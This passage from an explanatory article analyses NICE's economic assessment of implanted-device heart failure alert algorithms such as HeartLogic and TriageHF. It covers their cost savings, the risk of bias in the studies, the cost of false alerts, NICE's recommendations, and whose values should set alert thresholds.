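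Staff review every alert, and each high-risk alert leads to one clinic visit, which costs £169. An admission normally costs £3,758. The table shows the results per patient. Kenny and colleagues kept HeartLogic's price confidential, so the HeartLogic column uses the £3,650 list price given by NICE, plus £53 for staff training. The last two rows are calculated from their figures.

| Lifetime change with the algorithm | HeartLogic | TriageHF |
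|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 3.05 fewer | 3.66 fewer |
| Hospital costs | £12,757 less | £10,159 less |
| Clinic visits and alert reviews | £667 more | £255 more |
| System and training | £3,703 more | £857 more |
| QALYs | 0.01 more | 0.01 more |
| **Net saving** | **about £8,400** | **about £9,000** |
| **Fall in hospital costs needed to break even** | **30%** | **6%** |

Both algorithms save money and slightly improve health, but the health gain is less than four days in full health over a lifetime, so nearly all the benefit is financial. Kenny and colleagues had no usable evidence on admissions for CorVue and HeartInsight. They calculated that a 1% to 4% fall in admissions would cover the extra costs if the number of clinic visits stayed the same.

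They say HeartLogic and TriageHF also need to reduce admissions by only a few per cent. The table supports this for TriageHF, but at list price HeartLogic would need to reduce admissions by about 30% if it didn't also shorten them. Hospitals may get a discount. The model also assumes that HeartLogic shortens each stay from 16 days to 7, which would more than pay for the system by itself.

### Do the savings hold up?

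The model's 72% fall in admissions with HeartLogic comes from a study of 68 people, and its 58% fall with TriageHF comes from a study of 758. Kenny and colleagues rated the HeartLogic study at serious risk of bias and the TriageHF study at critical risk, their worst rating. In TriageHF data from before the COVID-19 pandemic, the fall was 31%. That figure and the smaller effects that Kenny and colleagues tested are still well above the break-even point.

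But the assumed effects are hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the alerts. In the model, TriageHF sends 4.7 high-risk alerts over a patient's lifetime and prevents 3.7 admissions, as if 78% of alerts each prevented one. For HeartLogic the figure is 39%. The accuracy that Cowie and colleagues found at the 20% cut-off would give a PPV of only about 19% at the TriageHF control group's admission rate of about 0.57 a year. Bias in the studies is the more likely explanation for much of the gap, although a clinic visit after an alert might also prevent later admissions by improving the patient's long-term treatment.

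Randomised trials suggest a smaller effect. Iqbal and colleagues' pooled estimate for digital alerts was an 8% fall in admissions, which could be due to chance. A fall of that size would be just enough to pay for TriageHF, but not for HeartLogic at list price. The trials tested other systems, so they don't rule out a larger benefit.

False alerts enter the model only through staff time and clinic visits. NICE says the model captures them "indirectly", because they affect the number of unscheduled visits. The model assumes 0.71 HeartLogic alerts per patient-year, true or false, but NICE cites a study of 1,458 people that found 1.48 false alerts per patient-year. The difference matters less than it seems, because HeartLogic still saved money when Kenny and colleagues quadrupled the number of unscheduled visits.

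The larger omission is harm to patients. A needless admission would show up in the admission rate if the comparison between patients were fair, but the model includes no cost for needless drugs or anxiety. Kenny and colleagues left out adverse events because no study linked any directly to the algorithms, but only two of the 42 studies reported adverse events at all. The researchers warn that the benefits of fewer admissions need to be weighed against overtreatment after alerts.

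The model compares using an algorithm with not using it, so it can't show which threshold is best, but its prices give a rough cost ratio. A false TriageHF alert costs about £196 for the review and the visit, so one admission costs as much as 19 false alerts. In the earlier TriageHF example, alerts were worth sending only if a miss was at least as bad as 21 false alerts. On health service costs alone, the clinic in that example should therefore switch the alerts off, even if acting on them prevented every admission they preceded. Phoning patients first would lower the cost of a false alert and could change that conclusion.

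Including deaths could also change the result. Suppose that one in ten missed deteriorations shortens a patient's life by five years. At the model's average quality of life for heart failure and £20,000 per QALY, the ratio rises from 19 to about 57, which would justify the 20% cut-off. But if acting on an alert prevents only a quarter of the harm, the ratio drops to about 14 and the alerts are again not worth sending.

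*From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) estimates that a missed case of atrial fibrillation, which can cause strokes, costs about $1,120. It multiplies a treatment cost of $44,929 per stroke by a 2.5% one-year risk of stroke. This leaves out most of the harm, including disability, death and the risk of stroke in later years. But it also counts every stroke after a missed diagnosis as avoidable, although treatment doesn't prevent them all.

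### What NICE recommended

NICE used Kenny and colleagues' assessment for its guidance of October 2024, a year before the journal version appeared. It made these recommendations for people with implanted heart devices:

| Algorithm | People with heart failure | People at risk of heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| HeartLogic, TriageHF | Option within a specialist heart failure service | Research only |
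| HeartInsight | Research only | Research only |
| CorVue | Do not use | Do not use |

NICE rejected CorVue because it missed signs of worsening heart failure and sent many false alerts. The committee acknowledged that the evidence for HeartLogic and TriageHF was weak, but thought they would still save money even if their effect were much smaller. It asked the companies to work with the health service to collect data on admissions, deaths and patients' experiences.

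The committee was less worried about overtreatment than Kenny and colleagues were. It considered needless treatment unlikely because staff review each alert alongside other clinical information and talk to the patient before treating. Members with specialist experience also said that false alerts created little work, since the first contact is usually a phone call. But doctors also examined patients after alerts in DOT-HF, and heart failure admissions still rose. That trial used OptiVol, a less accurate algorithm, so HeartLogic and TriageHF may do better, but staff review doesn't guarantee that a false alert is harmless.

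### Whose values should count?

The economic model mostly reflects the health service's costs. It subtracts 0.07 from a patient's quality-of-life score for the month of an admission, equivalent to losing about two days of full health. At £20,000 per QALY, that loss is worth about £117, compared with £3,758 for the hospital's costs. Kenny and colleagues did not involve patients or the public in their research.

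The case for using patients' values is that patients suffer the consequences of a missed deterioration. Boone and colleagues argue that evaluations of screening should account for how much people value extra detections. Van Calster and colleagues accept that the weight given to each error may vary with the patient's preferences, the health system and the clinician.

The case for using the service's values is that patients share staff time, so one patient's false alert can delay help for another. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. Its example is at most two alerts a day for a 20-bed intensive care unit, with at least one in three leading to action. Such a budget limits the burden on staff, but patients have no say in how many deteriorations the model misses under it.

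Some systems could technically let patients set their own thresholds. Clinicians can already adjust the thresholds of HeartLogic and HeartInsight. In van Westrhenen and colleagues' survey, parents wanted to train the seizure alarm by marking its alerts as right or wrong, but they also wanted to consult a neurologist before using it.

In the TriageHF example, if one patient chose the 10% cut-off instead of the 20% cut-off, there would be about two more alerts a year, costing roughly £440 if each led to a clinic visit. In return, an alert would precede one more admission about every 37 years. A frightened patient might still want the lower cut-off, but the service and other patients would bear the cost.

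Individual choice could also be unfair. In the bowel screening study, people who refused any trade were older and less educated than the others, and some may have misunderstood the question. NICE's committee heard that many people from ethnic minorities and poorer backgrounds don't seek help until they need emergency care. These people may be less likely to ask for a more sensitive setting, even if they would benefit most from one.

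A reasonable division is to let patients decide about the harms they bear and have the service value staff time the same for everyone. A patient could choose whether a doubtful alert at 3am should lead to a phone call or wait until morning, and whether to accept a precautionary admission. The service would decide how many alerts its nurses can answer, and would tell patients how many deteriorations it is likely to miss because of that limit.
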